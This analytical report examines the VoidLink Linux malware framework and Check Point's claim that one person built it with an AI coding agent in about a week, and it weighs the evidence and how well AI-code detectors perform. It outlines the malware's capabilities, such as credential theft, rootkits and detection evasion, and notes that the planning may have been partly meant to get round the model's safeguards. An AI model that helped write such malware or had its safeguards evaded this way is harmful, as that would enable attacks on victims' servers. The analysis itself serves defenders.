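# VoidLink and AI uplift for lone cybercriminals: reactions and significance

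## What VoidLink is and what was claimed about it

VoidLink is a malware framework, a collection of malicious programs that gives an intruder lasting, hidden control of Linux computers, especially servers rented from the large commercial clouds. The security company Check Point found early samples in December 2025. On 13 January 2026, Check Point Research's *Unveiling VoidLink* (2026) publicly described them as the work of highly skilled developers. One week later, Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026) revised that account, reporting that an AI coding tool had written almost all of the framework, probably under the direction of a single person, and that the first working version had taken less than a week.

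The revision made VoidLink a test case for what security specialists had long expected, that AI would multiply what attackers can do. Check Point Research noted that the solid evidence until then had mostly concerned inexperienced people, or malware that largely mirrored existing open-source tools. If one person can now produce what used to take a funded team, defenders have to expect good tools from many more sources. Whether VoidLink shows this depends a good deal on how good it is and how much its developer already knew.

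### The parts of a malware framework

A malware framework is a set of programs that work together and that its makers can extend, whereas much malware is a single program that does one job, such as stealing passwords or encrypting files. The part of a framework that runs on the victim's machine is called the implant. In *VoidLink*, an analysis for the security company Ontinue, Downing calls it "the agent component", but the term doesn't refer to AI agents here.

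The implant periodically contacts a command-and-control (C2) server, a computer the intruder controls, to collect instructions and send back data. Plugins are add-on modules, each with a narrow task such as listing a machine's users or copying its files. According to Check Point's plain-language summary, *VoidLink*, the operator can load, swap or remove plugins during an operation, so new functions do not require a new implant. A rootkit is software that hides an intruder's presence from the system's own tools. When an administrator lists the machine's running programs or open connections, the intruder's entries do not appear.

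Frameworks of this kind have existed for years. The best known is Cobalt Strike, a legitimate product that security testers use to imitate intruders. Ransomware groups have widely abused it, and Check Point thinks it probably inspired VoidLink's plugin system. Cisco Talos, the networking company's threat-research group, lists Manjusaka, Alchimist and SuperShell among the other frameworks in use. VoidLink made news mainly because of who had built it and how.

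### What VoidLink does

VoidLink is used after a break-in, so its operator needs another way onto the first machine. Once there, the implant identifies which cloud the machine belongs to. According to Check Point Research, in January it could recognise those of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and the Chinese companies Alibaba and Tencent. The developer planned to add three more. The implant also detects whether it is running inside a container, an isolated package in which cloud customers often run an application, and has functions for escaping to the machine underneath.

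Credentials are a main target of VoidLink, whose plugins collect passwords, login keys, browser data and the access tokens that programs use to identify themselves to cloud services. It also takes credentials for Git, which programmers use to store and share source code. Check Point Research inferred from this that software engineers might be among the intended victims, either for espionage or as a route into the products they build.

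Much of the framework is designed to avoid detection. The implant looks for security products on the machine, calculates a risk score and slows its activity where monitoring is heavy. It can disguise its traffic as ordinary web use, erase logs and delete itself if someone tampers with it. Its rootkits hide files, processes and network connections. *VoidLink threat analysis* (2026), from the cloud-security company Sysdig, describes one feature that the company's researchers had not seen in any documented malware, which is that the C2 server prepares a rootkit to fit each victim's version of Linux. Check Point judges that VoidLink is apparently meant for long-term access, surveillance and data collection, and sees no sign that it is meant for disruption.

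The operator runs everything from a Chinese-language web dashboard, which can also produce customised implants. At the time of the January report, the dashboard offered 37 plugins in seven categories, and most later accounts say "more than 30". That count somewhat overstates the framework's capabilities. The list that Check Point Research appended to its report includes a test plugin that does nothing, two that record only basic details of the machine, three pairs that appear to be an ordinary and a stealthier version of the same tool, and one that would not work as built. A feature for passing messages between infected machines was also unfinished. The remaining plugins still cover most of what an intruder would want to do inside a cloud network.

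Many of the samples still contained debugging information, which suggested that VoidLink was still in development. Check Point had seen no infections by mid-January, though Cisco Talos reported victims in February. Check Point also could not tell whether the developer meant to sell VoidLink as a testing product, offer it to criminals or deliver it to one customer.

### Coding agents and spec-driven development

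A coding agent plans, writes, runs and tests code with little step-by-step direction, whereas a chatbot user typically asks for a piece of code and pastes in the answer. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) describes how ordinary software development moved towards such agents during 2025, with tools such as Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and TRAE. In spec-driven development, the method that goes with these agents, the developer first sets down in detail what the software must do, which coding rules apply and which tests it must pass, then divides the work into sprints, short stages that each end in working code. The agent implements one sprint at a time, and the developer can save the code after each one and return to that version if the agent breaks something later. The developer acts much like a product owner in a software company, who decides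 what to build, inspects the result and changes the plan.

According to Check Point, VoidLink's developer worked this way with TRAE SOLO, the paid coding agent in the TRAE programming environment from the Chinese company ByteDance. The agent wrote most of the plan as well as the code. Check Point contrasts this approach with the usual practice on criminal forums, where people ask a model for malware much as they would type a query into a search engine.

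### Three forms of AI uplift

AI uplift is what a person can do with AI beyond what the same person could do without it. Nobody has observed VoidLink's developer attempting the project without AI, so one side of that comparison is missing. Writers on the case have also used the term "AI uplift" to mean at least three different things.

Speed uplift means doing the same work in less time. Sysdig described this kind of uplift when it judged that VoidLink's author was most likely a skilled Chinese-speaking developer who used AI to write routine code but supplied the architecture and security expertise themselves.

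Scale uplift lets one person do work that would otherwise need several people. Check Point Research described a single actor building complex systems at a pace that had previously required coordinated teams. Cisco Talos put VoidLink's reported timeline at around two months and made a weaker claim, that even a small team would have found it hard to meet without an AI programming tool.

Skill uplift, the most worrying form, is when AI helps a person produce something they could not have produced on their own, however much time they had. Downing saw VoidLink as a sign that AI had lowered the skill needed to make a working, hard-to-detect implant.

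Speed uplift can also amount to scale uplift, because a job that would take one programmer several years is in practice a job for a team, and the programmer alone would probably never start it. Both make existing experts more productive, whereas skill uplift increases the number of people who can do expert work. A record of one person finishing a large project in a few days is good evidence of speed and scale uplift but weak evidence of skill uplift, since an expert and a novice with a very capable agent might leave similar records. Check Point itself credited the developer with "deep security knowledge" in its March digest and did not present him or her as a novice.

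### The claim and its five parts

Later accounts often made broader claims than Check Point had. Ankura, a consulting firm, told readers of its regular briefing on cyber threats on 23 January that lone actors could now make malware "that rivals the capabilities of large cybercriminal organizations". Ansaldo (2026), in *How VoidLink Signals the Dawn of Machine-Built Malware*, wrote that researchers had long warned that AI could let one operator rival a whole development team, and that two investigations of VoidLink argued this had now happened.

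The full claim is that VoidLink is the first documented case of one person using AI to reach the capability of a professional group, meaning the ability to produce tools of the standard expected from an experienced, funded team. This claim contains five statements, and each needs its own evidence.

1. AI wrote it. Check Point Research says "almost entirely", relying on development files that the developer left exposed on a server. The main rival reading is Sysdig's, in which AI filled in the routine parts of a human design.

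2. One person directed it. In January Check Point Research wrote that this was "likely". By March its digest had dropped the qualification, while Cisco Talos had written in February that the development seemed to be split into teams.

3. It took under a week. The January report applies this to the first working implant, and says that the project had passed 88,000 lines of code by 4 December 2025. The March digest applies it to the whole of what it calls a 30-week engineering effort for three teams, which is a much larger claim. Development clearly went on after the first week, since Check Point watched the framework grow.

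4. It is of professional standard. Check Point had formed this opinion before it knew of the AI's part, which makes the opinion more useful than praise given afterwards. Cisco Talos called VoidLink "defense contractor grade", citing its record of every operator's actions and its separate levels of user permission, yet also described it as a near-production-ready proof of concept. Downing considered it deployable but found debugging messages in the finished implant that professional malware developers usually strip out.

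5. It was the first. Check Point's January phrase was "the first evidently documented case", and it concerned advanced malware, not AI-written malware in general. The Hacker News (2026), a security news site, settled for "one of the first instances". Check Point's wording leaves room for earlier cases that nobody detected, and the company itself asked how many other AI-built frameworks had left no trace of their origin.

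Any of these claims could be wrong without the others being wrong. If several people directed the agent, VoidLink would still be a striking example of AI-written malware, but it would no longer show what a lone criminal can do. If the implant took a week and the rest took two months, the case for scale uplift would still hold, but the estimated uplift would be smaller. Whether VoidLink was the first case matters least, at least to anyone defending a network, because a second or third would call for the same precautions. The judgement of quality matters most and is the hardest to settle, because Check Point, Talos and Ontinue each apply their own standard, and none of them compares VoidLink feature by feature with a tool known to come from a funded team. Even a favourable judgement would apply only to making tools. A criminal organisation also has to find victims, break in and profit from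 the access, and a well-made framework leaves most of that work to do.

### Dates of publication

The main publications appeared within eleven weeks of each other. Infosecurity Magazine's *VoidLink Malware Exhibits Multi-Cloud Capabilities and AI Code* gives the date of Ontinue's analysis, and VPN Central's *VoidLink rootkit uses eBPF and kernel modules to hide deep inside Linux* gives the date of Elastic's.

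- 13 January 2026: Check Point Research describes VoidLink and credits skilled developers.
- 16 January: Sysdig examines the programs and puts the probability of AI assistance at 70–80%.
- 20 January: Ankura (2026) covers VoidLink in its CTIX briefing as an advanced cloud threat, without mentioning AI authorship.
- 20 January: Check Point Research reports that AI wrote almost all of it, probably for one person.
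- 23 January: Ankura returns to VoidLink in CTIX, now as an example of what individuals can do with AI.
- 9 February: Downing publishes Ontinue's analysis of the implant.
- 10 February: Cisco Talos links VoidLink to a group of intruders that it calls UAT-9921.
- 26 March: Elastic Security Labs' *Illuminating VoidLink* analyses source code for the rootkits and supports the finding of AI authorship.
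- 29 March: Check Point Research restates its finding, in stronger terms, in its digest for January and February.

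## Check Point's case for one developer and one week

In its first report, on 13 January, Check Point Research attributed VoidLink to "Chinese-affiliated developers", in the plural, but could not establish their exact affiliation. They knew Go, Zig, C and React, a web interface toolkit, and understood operating systems in depth. New samples appeared quickly and differed in many ways, which suggested that the developers were preparing VoidLink for real use. Its overall design and "thorough documentation" suggested a commercial purpose.

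This was a sensible inference by the standards of the time. Few programmers are good in several languages and also understand the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, where the most powerful rootkits work. A project that needs all these skills usually has several specialists and someone paying them. The report did not estimate how many people had worked on VoidLink or for how long. Check Point Research later recalled in its March digest that it had first suspected a coordinated team working for months. In a statement printed in *The long-awaited era of sophisticated AI-generated malware has likely begun*, an article in the Israeli business newspaper Calcalist, the company said it had suspected a well-resourced organisation with a commercial purpose or a plan for targeted espionage.

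A week after its first report, Check Point still thought highly of the malware but had withdrawn its opinion of who made it, citing new evidence from the developer's own server.

### The open directory

Check Point Research was monitoring the servers connected with VoidLink when it found an open directory, a folder on a web server that shows its list of files to anyone who visits. The directory held source code, planning documents and other parts of the project, including helper files that TRAE creates automatically to preserve the main points of a developer's instructions to the model. The developer had apparently copied the helper files to the server along with the code.

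One helper file, in Chinese, records how the project began. The developer pointed the model to an existing code repository and an existing text file about C2 architecture, and asked for an architecture summary and a technical roadmap before any code was written. Check Point Research could not tell whether the developer planned first for efficiency or partly to get round the model's safeguards.

The planning material filled eleven kinds of folder and included schedules, designs, coding standards, progress reports, bug reports with summaries of the fixes, test results and deployment guides. The earliest document is dated 27 November 2025 and sets out 20 weeks of sprints for three teams: a Core Team writing in Zig, an Arsenal Team in C and a Backend Team in Go. The implant, the plugins and the server use the same three languages. Elsewhere, the files describe a 30-week project, and Check Point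 Research does not explain the difference.

The researchers concluded that a language model had invented the three teams named in the plans. They acknowledged that three teams with a schedule of more than half a year looked like a well-funded organisation, which fitted the first assessment. But they had been following new versions of VoidLink since December, and it was gaining functions far faster than the schedule allowed. The plans also had the consistent formatting and exceptional detail typical of a language model's writing, and the researchers had the helper file in which the developer had asked for a plan of this kind. According to Calcalist, development outpaced the schedule because the model had written it for human programmers and then done the work itself.

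The documentation's thoroughness is weak evidence on its own for either a commercial product or AI-generated work. It suggested a commercial product on 13 January, but on 20 January Check Point Research treated it as normal for AI output.

The researchers put more weight on the match between the code and the coding rules that came with the plan. The recovered source followed these rules for writing and maintaining code so closely, in conventions, structure and implementation patterns, that the researchers saw "little room for doubt" that the rules had guided the work. Their published illustration compares the standard headers of the source files. They give no measure of similarity for the rest of the code.

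If the match is as close as Check Point Research says, the plan was neither a decoy nor an abandoned draft. The match does not show who followed the rules, since software companies write similar ones for human staff. It could also have arisen because the model drew the rules from existing code. Check Point Research answers that the earlier codebase was minimal and that the project later replaced all of it. But it inferred the size of that codebase from the helper file and has not published the earlier code.

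The TRAE files, the style of the plans, the match with the rulebook and the pace of development together make a strong case for AI authorship. Elastic Security Labs later reached the same conclusion from a separate leak of rootkit code, which also showed that a person had tested and revised the rootkits through at least four generations.

### The two dates and the line count

The week runs from 27 November, the date of the earliest plan, to 4 December, the date of a test report. VoidLink was functional by then, according to the report. That is seven days, so "under a week" is accurate only if the implant already worked before 4 December, which is possible.

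Evidence independent of the developer's own files supports the later date. By about 4 December, somebody had submitted a compiled version of VoidLink to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs and that researchers search for new malware. Check Point Research's investigation began with this submission.

The earlier date has no comparable support. A timestamp on a plan shows roughly when the plan appeared, and Check Point Research wrote only that development "likely" began in late November. The architecture file and the small codebase predate the plan by an unknown margin, and someone else may have written them. SOLO's release history is consistent with a November start but doesn't establish one. On Product Hunt, a site for presenting new software, the TRAE team announced that SOLO would open to everyone on 12 November, fifteen days before the first plan. But the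 site's *Trae* page also lists a SOLO launch in July. Cisco Talos, which knows of victims from September, thinks the leaked plans belong to version 2.0 of VoidLink. If so, the week produced a new version of something that already worked.

The researchers' investigation began with the VirusTotal submission at the end of the week in question, so they did not watch that week's work. The growth they saw "in near real time" must belong to December and early January. Infosecurity Magazine's *VoidLink Linux Malware Was Built Using an AI Agent, Researchers Reveal* puts the observed development at four weeks, which would fit this period, though the figure is not in Check Point Research's own report. The evidence for the first week therefore comes from the developer's files, while the researchers observed the following weeks directly. Both kinds of evidence indicate fast work, but only the files support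 the most quoted number.

The count of more than 88,000 lines also comes from the project's test report. Check Point Research had the source code and could presumably have counted the lines itself, but it gives the report's figure. Check Point does not say whether the total includes tests, comments or remnants of the original codebase. These gaps don't make 88,000 lines an unlikely week's output for a coding agent. But the count measures how much text the project contained, so it is weak evidence of how much code the malware needed.

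### Why one person

Check Point Research judged in January that VoidLink was likely the work of one developer. Its report includes no account name, record of who changed which file, or correspondence, and the researchers reached their conclusion mostly by elimination. The quality of the malware, the range of languages and later the three-team plan had suggested a team, but an AI agent could account for all of them, in which case one person would have been enough.

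That is a fair use of "likely". But the argument removes the evidence for a large organisation without giving much evidence against a small group. Two or three people sharing a server and a TRAE subscription might have left the same files.

The missing conversation history would help most here. The helper files preserve the original guidance but lack much of what the developer typed afterwards. With the whole exchange, an analyst could see whether the instructions read like one person's, how often the developer corrected the model, and whether the corrections needed expert knowledge. Without it, the phrase "almost entirely" is also hard to interpret precisely. Check Point Research says the developer still had to test and integrate the code and refine the specifications, and nobody outside the project knows how many hours that took.

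The architecture file matters for the same reason. Check Point Research thinks it probably held the initial design of the C2 platform. If the developer wrote it from experience, they did some of the hardest thinking in VoidLink themselves, before the week began. If they took it from another tool or had a model draft it, the AI uplift looks larger. The published material does not show which of these happened.

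### The replication

The researchers also tried the method themselves. The developer had used the paid agent for planning, but the leaked documents already contained the design, so the researchers skipped that stage and used the ordinary edition of TRAE. They gave a model the specifications and had it implement the framework one sprint at a time. For each sprint, it had coding rules, a list of features and acceptance criteria (the conditions software must meet to count as finished), and the results were checked with tests.

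The model's code came to resemble VoidLink's in structure and content. Check Point Research illustrates this with the layout of the source files after the second sprint. It attributes the resemblance to the detailed specifications, which left little room for interpretation. It also thinks other coding agents would have worked as well as TRAE. The choice of model still affected the quality and style of the code.

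The researchers followed the reconstructed workflow and got similar results, which makes the workflow more believable. Their results also counter the possible objection that no commercial tool of the time could have turned such documents into such code.

The exercise is much weaker evidence about what the developer could do. The researchers began with finished specifications, whereas the developer began with an architecture file and a small codebase. The researchers had also spent weeks analysing VoidLink and knew what a correct result looked like. They do not report how long the exercise took, whether they completed every sprint or whether the result matched the original's stealth on a real machine. Some resemblance was also inevitable, because a specification detailed enough to fix the features and coding conventions would lead a human programmer to write similar code. A test of skill uplift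 would have to give someone less expert only the opening instructions, which Check Point Research did not attempt.

### How the wording changed

Check Point soon dropped the qualification "likely" from its claim that VoidLink had a lone developer. Its blog post for general readers, *VoidLink Signals the Start of a New Era in AI-Generated Malware*, was as careful as the research report of 20 January, but the statement that Calcalist printed at the time described VoidLink as "spyware built by a single actor". Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026), published in July, stated the lone developer as fact in a list of key findings.

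| Source | Who made VoidLink | What happened in the week | State of the malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check Point Research, 13 January | "Chinese-affiliated developers" | No estimate | In-progress builds, most components close to completion |
| Check Point Research, 20 January | "Likely" a single individual | A first functional implant | Developing towards a full operational platform |
| Check Point, company blog | "What appears to be a single actor" | A functional stage | Early in development, not used in attacks |
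| Calcalist, quoting the company | "A single actor" | An operational stage | Mature, with advanced functions |
| Check Point Research, 29 March | "A single developer" | A 30-week effort for three teams | Deployment-ready |
| Check Point Research, 14 July | "One developer" | An 88,000-line framework | Deployment-ready |

The March digest presents no new evidence that VoidLink had a single developer. It relies on the same exposed files, but says they "revealed" what Check Point had presented as likely in January. The company may have learned more by then, but it did not publish it in the digest.

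The files also do not support the digest's larger claim that the developer carried out the whole 30-week plan in one week. The 30 weeks are a language model's estimate of how long imaginary teams would take, and nobody has checked it against real teams. The developer also did not finish the plan in a week, since Check Point Research's own report still listed unfinished parts nearly seven weeks after the plan's first document.

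"Deployment-ready" is easier to defend, though the digest omits the victims that Cisco Talos had reported in February, which are better evidence of readiness than any test report. Check Point Research also calls VoidLink "indistinguishable from professional team-based engineering". The best support for that phrase is that Check Point itself first mistook VoidLink for the work of a team.

### Should analysts assume AI involvement?

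One of the two lessons the digest draws from the case is that AI-assisted development now produces malware that works in real operations. One good example is enough to show that this can happen, and VoidLink is one, whatever the exact timetable. A single case can't show how often it happens, and the digest's own survey of criminal forums found mostly unsophisticated use of AI.

The other lesson is that AI's part in VoidLink was invisible until an unrelated security mistake exposed it, so analysts should assume AI involvement by default, even without visible signs. In the digest's key findings, Check Point Research also gives a milder version, asking only that analysts consider AI-assisted development "a possibility from the outset".

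"Invisible" is too strong a word for the AI assistance in VoidLink itself. Check Point's first report did not identify the signs, but Sysdig, working from the compiled programs, judged AI assistance probable four days before Check Point announced its discovery. The leaked files came close to proving what Sysdig had suspected.

VoidLink may have been an unusually easy case, however, because its developer left so much debugging information in the samples. Zorz (2026), in *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope*, interviewed Lindsay Kaye, who leads threat intelligence at HUMAN Security. In malicious scripts, which an analyst can read as written, she looks for tidy comments on every function, sometimes with emojis. Compiling a program removes the comments, though log messages with uniform structure and good grammar can survive. Deliberate scrambling of the code makes any judgement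 harder still. The absence of such signs therefore proves little, and this part of Check Point's advice is sound. Kaye also warns that not every program with these signs came from a model.

Other evidence suggests that signs of AI are often present in malware but hard to interpret. *MASCOT-Android* (2026) ran AI-code detectors over a collection of Android malware source code. Very strong signs of AI assistance were uncommon, but a substantial number of specimens showed moderate ones. Malware authors often copy from each other, so a moderate score may mean that the author used a model or borrowed code from someone who did. Arctic Wolf, a security company, found access keys for language-model services in about 7% of a set of AI-assisted samples. Such a key is clear evidence that the malware can call a model while it runs, but a human could still have written all of the code.

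False alarms are also a problem. Sophos' *Fake AI, real malware* reviewed 86 of the company's cases from the year to June 2026 that had been tagged as involving AI, and confirmed that attackers had used AI in 34. The review covered intrusions and other incidents, and considered more than whether AI had written the malware. Still, fewer than half the tags were confirmed, which is a reason to be cautious about applying the label to other cases.

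Elsewhere in the digest, Check Point Research observes that criminals are adopting the same tools as legitimate programmers, which is a better reason for the default assumption. If most programmers use coding agents, most malware authors probably will too. But then the assumption becomes nearly useless for telling one piece of malware from another. I think the practical lesson of VoidLink is narrower and more useful than the digest's, namely that a polished program in several languages is no longer good evidence of a large team.

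### Frameworks that left no trace

Check Point Research ends its January report by asking how many other AI-built frameworks have left no trace. The company had learned how VoidLink was made only because it could see the developer's working files, and it almost never gets that kind of access. In March it added that the extent of the change is hard to measure because the more capable actors leave far fewer traces on open forums.

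The worry is reasonable, and later discoveries fit it. *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (The DFIR Report, 2026) draws on an exposed server to describe a campaign of mass break-ins in which the operator used Claude Code and another AI tool, OpenClaw. The primary source for all the evidence in CloudSEK's *AI agent driven offensive operation crypto wallet credential compromise* was an open listing of the operator's home directory. Both cases concern the use of AI to run attacks more than to build a framework. As with VoidLink, outsiders learned the details because somebody had left a server open.

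The argument cannot show how many cases there are, though, because nobody knows how often developers who build such a framework with AI expose the evidence by mistake. If one in ten do, one known case would suggest about ten in all, but if half do, it would suggest two. Even if the rate were known, a single case would give only a rough guess.

The rate might be fairly high, because coding agents leave a developer with more to clean up. They produce plans, reports and helper files that a programmer working by hand would never write, and TRAE made some of VoidLink's files without being asked. There had also been little time for hidden cases to build up when Check Point Research first asked its question, since agents capable of such work had come into general use only during 2025. That limit has weakened as more time has passed.

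Studies of known AI-assisted malware do little to fill the gap because they only include samples with visible signs of AI use. Arctic Wolf reports that only 1.4% of its AI-assisted samples matched known groups, according to a passage reposted by Brkdncr, a user of the discussion site Lemmy. The company infers that unknown or less skilled people are behind most of the increase, but its collection would not include malware from a careful expert who had removed the signs.

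In November 2026 Kaye told Zorz that in her current job she had not reverse engineered any malware written fully by AI, "at least to my knowledge". She considered VoidLink to be malware of this kind. Her work centres on advertising fraud, so she probably sees few malware frameworks for cloud servers. An analyst could also examine one written by AI without recognising it as such, if its debugging information had been removed and its planning files were not exposed online.

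## Sysdig, Ontinue and Elastic: what the code itself showed

Three security companies looked for signs of AI in VoidLink's code without using the leaked planning files. Sysdig examined five compiled programs in January 2026, Ontinue examined one in February, and Elastic Security Labs examined source code in March. All three found signs of AI, but they disagreed about the person using it. Sysdig inferred that a skilled developer had used AI to work faster. Ontinue inferred that the author had left the work to a coding agent and hardly checked the result. Elastic thought someone with moderate knowledge of Linux could have built the rootkits by testing repeatedly.

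The three analyses are not fully independent. The digital fingerprint of the file Downing analysed for Ontinue matches one of Sysdig's five, so two of the conflicting judgements concern the same program. Only Sysdig published before Check Point announced that AI had written VoidLink. By February, anyone looking for signs of AI in it had good reason to expect some, and Elastic presented its findings as support for Check Point's. So only Sysdig's estimate tests whether an analyst can recognise AI authorship without already knowing the answer.

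### Sysdig's estimate

Compiling removes comments, but Sysdig could read some of VoidLink's because one of the implants contained source code for the rootkits. Another program still had its debugging symbols, the names programmers give to parts of their code.

Sysdig listed four signs that AI had helped write VoidLink's code. Debug messages had the same format in every module. Decoy replies built into the malware contained the name "John Doe", which Sysdig considered typical of the examples that language models learn from. These replies also covered every possible field, as a template would. Interfaces and plugins were all labeled "v3".

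Any of these signs could appear in human-written code. A shared logging function gives every message the same format, "John Doe" is the usual English placeholder, and a team that releases its modules together may give them the same version number. The four signs are stronger evidence together than separately, but they aren't independent, because a single company style guide could account for several of them.

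Sysdig put the probability that AI helped at all with VoidLink at 70–80%, which seems reasonable for evidence of this kind, though it did not explain how it reached the figure. It did not estimate how much of the code AI wrote, and offered only a "most likely scenario" in which a skilled developer designed VoidLink and AI wrote the routine parts, such as debug messages and templates.

Sysdig believed this developer was involved because the Chinese comments were technically precise and did not read like machine translation, the code showed deep knowledge of the Linux kernel, and the choice of Zig, an uncommon programming language, seemed deliberate. Sysdig also saw habits it associated with real experience of simulated attacks, such as downloads that can resume after an interruption and several fallback methods.

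This half of the argument now looks weaker. Language models write fluent Chinese without translating it from English, and Check Point's files later showed that the developer had instructed the model in Chinese. Models have also learned a great deal about the Linux kernel. Sysdig itself observed that VoidLink's individual techniques were already well documented, so a model could have learned them from public sources. The choice of Zig is better evidence of a human decision, but a person can choose a programming language without being good at it. The apparently new idea of having the server prepare a rootkit for each victim is more interesting, but nobody outside the project knows whether it came from the developer or the model.

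If Check Point's "almost entirely" is right, Sysdig correctly detected the AI and underestimated its share of the work.

### Ontinue's numbered phases

Downing found that VoidLink's start-up routine logs its progress in numbered phases, up to phase 8, but there is no phase 7 and two functions are both labelled phase 5. He took this as a sign that a model had written the code in answer to separate prompts, with nothing to keep the numbering consistent. A pattern-matching script turned up more log messages that he considered typical of AI, some with rows of equals signs and others with formal phrases containing words such as "successfully".

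Downing wrote that professional malware developers keep their logging minimal or cryptic and strip out debugging information. VoidLink's author had done neither, which Downing took as a sign of "little oversight" and heavy reliance on a coding agent. He concluded that malware this capable had become easier to produce.

Bad numbering is weak evidence of AI, since people also delete a step and forget to renumber the rest. It is better evidence that nobody tidied the code. Sysdig's analysis contains two similar oddities. Two of the rootkit's control channels use swapped numbers for the same pair of commands, which Sysdig took to mean that the two parts had developed separately. In Sysdig's table of timing settings, one maximum delay is shorter than the delay it should limit. Unless Sysdig mislabelled the values, that looks like a mistake a careful reader would have caught.

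Downing's argument is weaker when he infers a lower skill barrier from untidy code. Removing log messages takes only a build setting or one more instruction to the agent, so an expert could also have left them in. The developer may not have cared or may not have finished. Check Point had described the samples as in-progress builds, and collections of AI-related malware contain a lot of material that never reaches a victim. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, looked for 405 samples of AI-enabled malware on its customers' machines and found only 12.

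Downing rejected this explanation for VoidLink, which he called "not a proof of concept" because it had a real C2 server behind it. But a developer testing an implant also needs a server. The victims Cisco Talos reported a day later are better evidence for Downing's conclusion.

### Elastic's version history

Elastic had the best material for judging how the work was done. During an investigation, its researchers found a dump of source code, compiled programs and scripts for VoidLink's rootkits. They attributed it to the same Chinese-speaking developer because the comments and the cloud provider matched. One of the two server addresses in the dump is the one Sysdig and Downing found in the implants, so the attribution looks sound.

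The files contained at least four generations of the rootkits, for versions of Linux from CentOS 7 to Ubuntu 22.04. In a test folder, Elastic counted ten successive attempts at one component and six at another.

Elastic's main evidence of AI was a change log at the top of one file. It divided the work into five phases, for security errors, stealth, compatibility, stability and defence, and labels in the code tied each fix to its phase. Elastic thought this read like a series of requests to a chatbot, each for one kind of improvement. The comments explained basic points as a tutorial would, and one described what a three-line loop did. Every file had the same decorative section headings. Some files also contained notes on a first approach, a second approach and something else to try, which Elastic compared to a model's reasoning left in its output.

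The researchers were equally sure that a person had taken part. The dump included rootkits compiled for particular versions of Linux and a start-up script that connected them to the rest of an intruder's tools. The ten attempts showed real cycles of testing and debugging. Elastic concluded that a person had most likely set the requirements and tested the results on real systems, while the model wrote the first versions and corrected them in response to error reports.

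The real server addresses in the usage examples are weaker evidence than Elastic suggests. Elastic took them as a sign that somebody had used the rootkits on "actual targets", but its own list of indicators describes both addresses as the operator's, and one is VoidLink's C2 server. The developer was more likely testing the rootkits on their own machines. That still supports Elastic's account of how the work was done, but it is not evidence of victims.

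Elastic's account is the best supported of the three because it rests on a history of changes, whereas Sysdig and Ontinue saw only finished programs. But it covers only a small part of VoidLink. The three stand-alone versions of the rootkit have 767, 876 and 1,148 lines, and the whole project has more than 88,000. The developer may have tested the rootkit more than the rest, because a mistake in the kernel can crash the whole machine.

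### Opposite readings of the same features

Analysts have also interpreted the same features of code in opposite ways. Sysdig and Elastic both quote a Chinese comment from the rootkit's source about one method being "more stable" than another. Sysdig credited the comments in this code to a human expert, while Elastic thought their style suggested a model had written them. One comment that Sysdig reproduces as a sign of expertise is a heading between two rows of equals signs, the kind of decoration Downing listed as a sign of AI.

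The fallback methods that Sysdig took as a sign of practical experience could also be a sign of AI-generated code. The security company Huntress recovered a script from a break-in in June and considered its "multiple fallback methods" over-engineering typical of AI, according to SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026). Huntress's other reasons to suspect AI included a placeholder server name and a title that described the script as "100% Working" and "FULLY FIXED".

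Placeholder names are also ambiguous evidence of AI use. Kaye, the analyst at HUMAN Security, told Zorz that they suggest the malware's author did not write the code. But she had seen them for years in example code online, which an author may have copied by hand or received from a model.

| Feature | Taken as a sign of AI | Another reading |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese comments in the rootkit source | Elastic: they explain too much | Sysdig: a human expert wrote them |
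| Rows of equals signs | Downing | Sysdig reproduces an example as expert work |
| Several fallback methods | Huntress, in a different script | Sysdig: practical experience |
| Placeholder names | Sysdig and Huntress | Kaye: example code, possibly copied by hand |

### How far style can prove AI authorship

Software that tells AI code from human code can be much less accurate when a file contains both. In *From Tokens to Files*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a detector and set it to falsely flag about 1% of human files. One version scored between 83 and 91 out of 100 on files that current models had written from scratch. It scored only about 50 on human files in which a model had filled in passages, where calling every file human would have scored about 40. False alarms stayed under 1% on 19,445 files from code repositories created before 2022.

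Style can therefore be good evidence when AI has written a whole file, as Check Point says it did for most of VoidLink. Style would be a much poorer guide if Sysdig was right that a person and a model shared the writing. The detector also worked from source code, which malware analysts seldom have.

VoidLink's unusual subject matter also makes it harder for detectors to tell whether AI wrote the code. *AICD Bench* (Orel, Azizov and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on two million samples from 77 models. The average score was 0.63 out of 1 on familiar languages and familiar kinds of program, but 0.20 when only the language was familiar. Some human-written samples were misclassified by every detector, although the researchers could see no resemblance to AI output. The benchmark's nine languages do not include Zig, the language of VoidLink's implant, and few detectors can have been trained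 on many kernel rootkits.

Orel and colleagues also tested whether detectors could recognise code that a model had completed or rewritten from a human original. The best detector labelled 58% of it as entirely AI-generated. A human analyst might also wrongly conclude from a model's style that the model had supplied the ideas. Style is therefore particularly poor evidence that code is entirely AI-generated, and Check Point's version of that claim depends on the planning files.

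Human analysts can consider more than a detector does, such as where a file came from and what it is for. But they rely on many of the same surface features, which can mislead in both directions. *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026) describes typical errors of one detector, including labelling a terse human program as AI and a heavily commented AI program as a human tutorial. Elastic used the same kind of comments as evidence that a model wrote the code. Its reasoning is better than the detector's, because Elastic asked whether an experienced kernel programmer would write such comments. But a beginner might, and so might someone writing for colleagues.

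*Code Detectors Have a Half-Life* (Djire, 2026) found that two dedicated detectors labelled almost every sample as AI-generated, including the human-written ones. One of them was GPT-Sniffer, which *MASCOT-Android* had used with GPTZero to look for AI-generated code in Android malware. GPTZero also did poorly in Djire's test. The test included only 18 human-written programs, all short, so it does not overturn the Android study, but it is a reason to doubt the moderate AI scores that many of that study's specimens received.

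Djire attributes the failure to detectors going out of date as models change. His results do not really show this, because the AI samples came from older systems such as ChatGPT and StarCoder, and the errors were on human code. He also asked general-purpose models to judge the same programs. GPT-5-mini did best when he just asked it who had written the code, and worse when he told it to examine features such as comments and names first, though the same instructions helped some other models.

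VoidLink's formal status messages have the uniform, grammatical style that Kaye looks for in compiled malware. She also expects AI-written code to look "planned out" and to follow good design practice. When code is deliberately scrambled, she finds it hard to tell whether the author invented the scrambling method or got it from a model. Some traces of style may still survive compilation, as Rosenblum and colleagues found in work on identifying programmers, reviewed in *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025).

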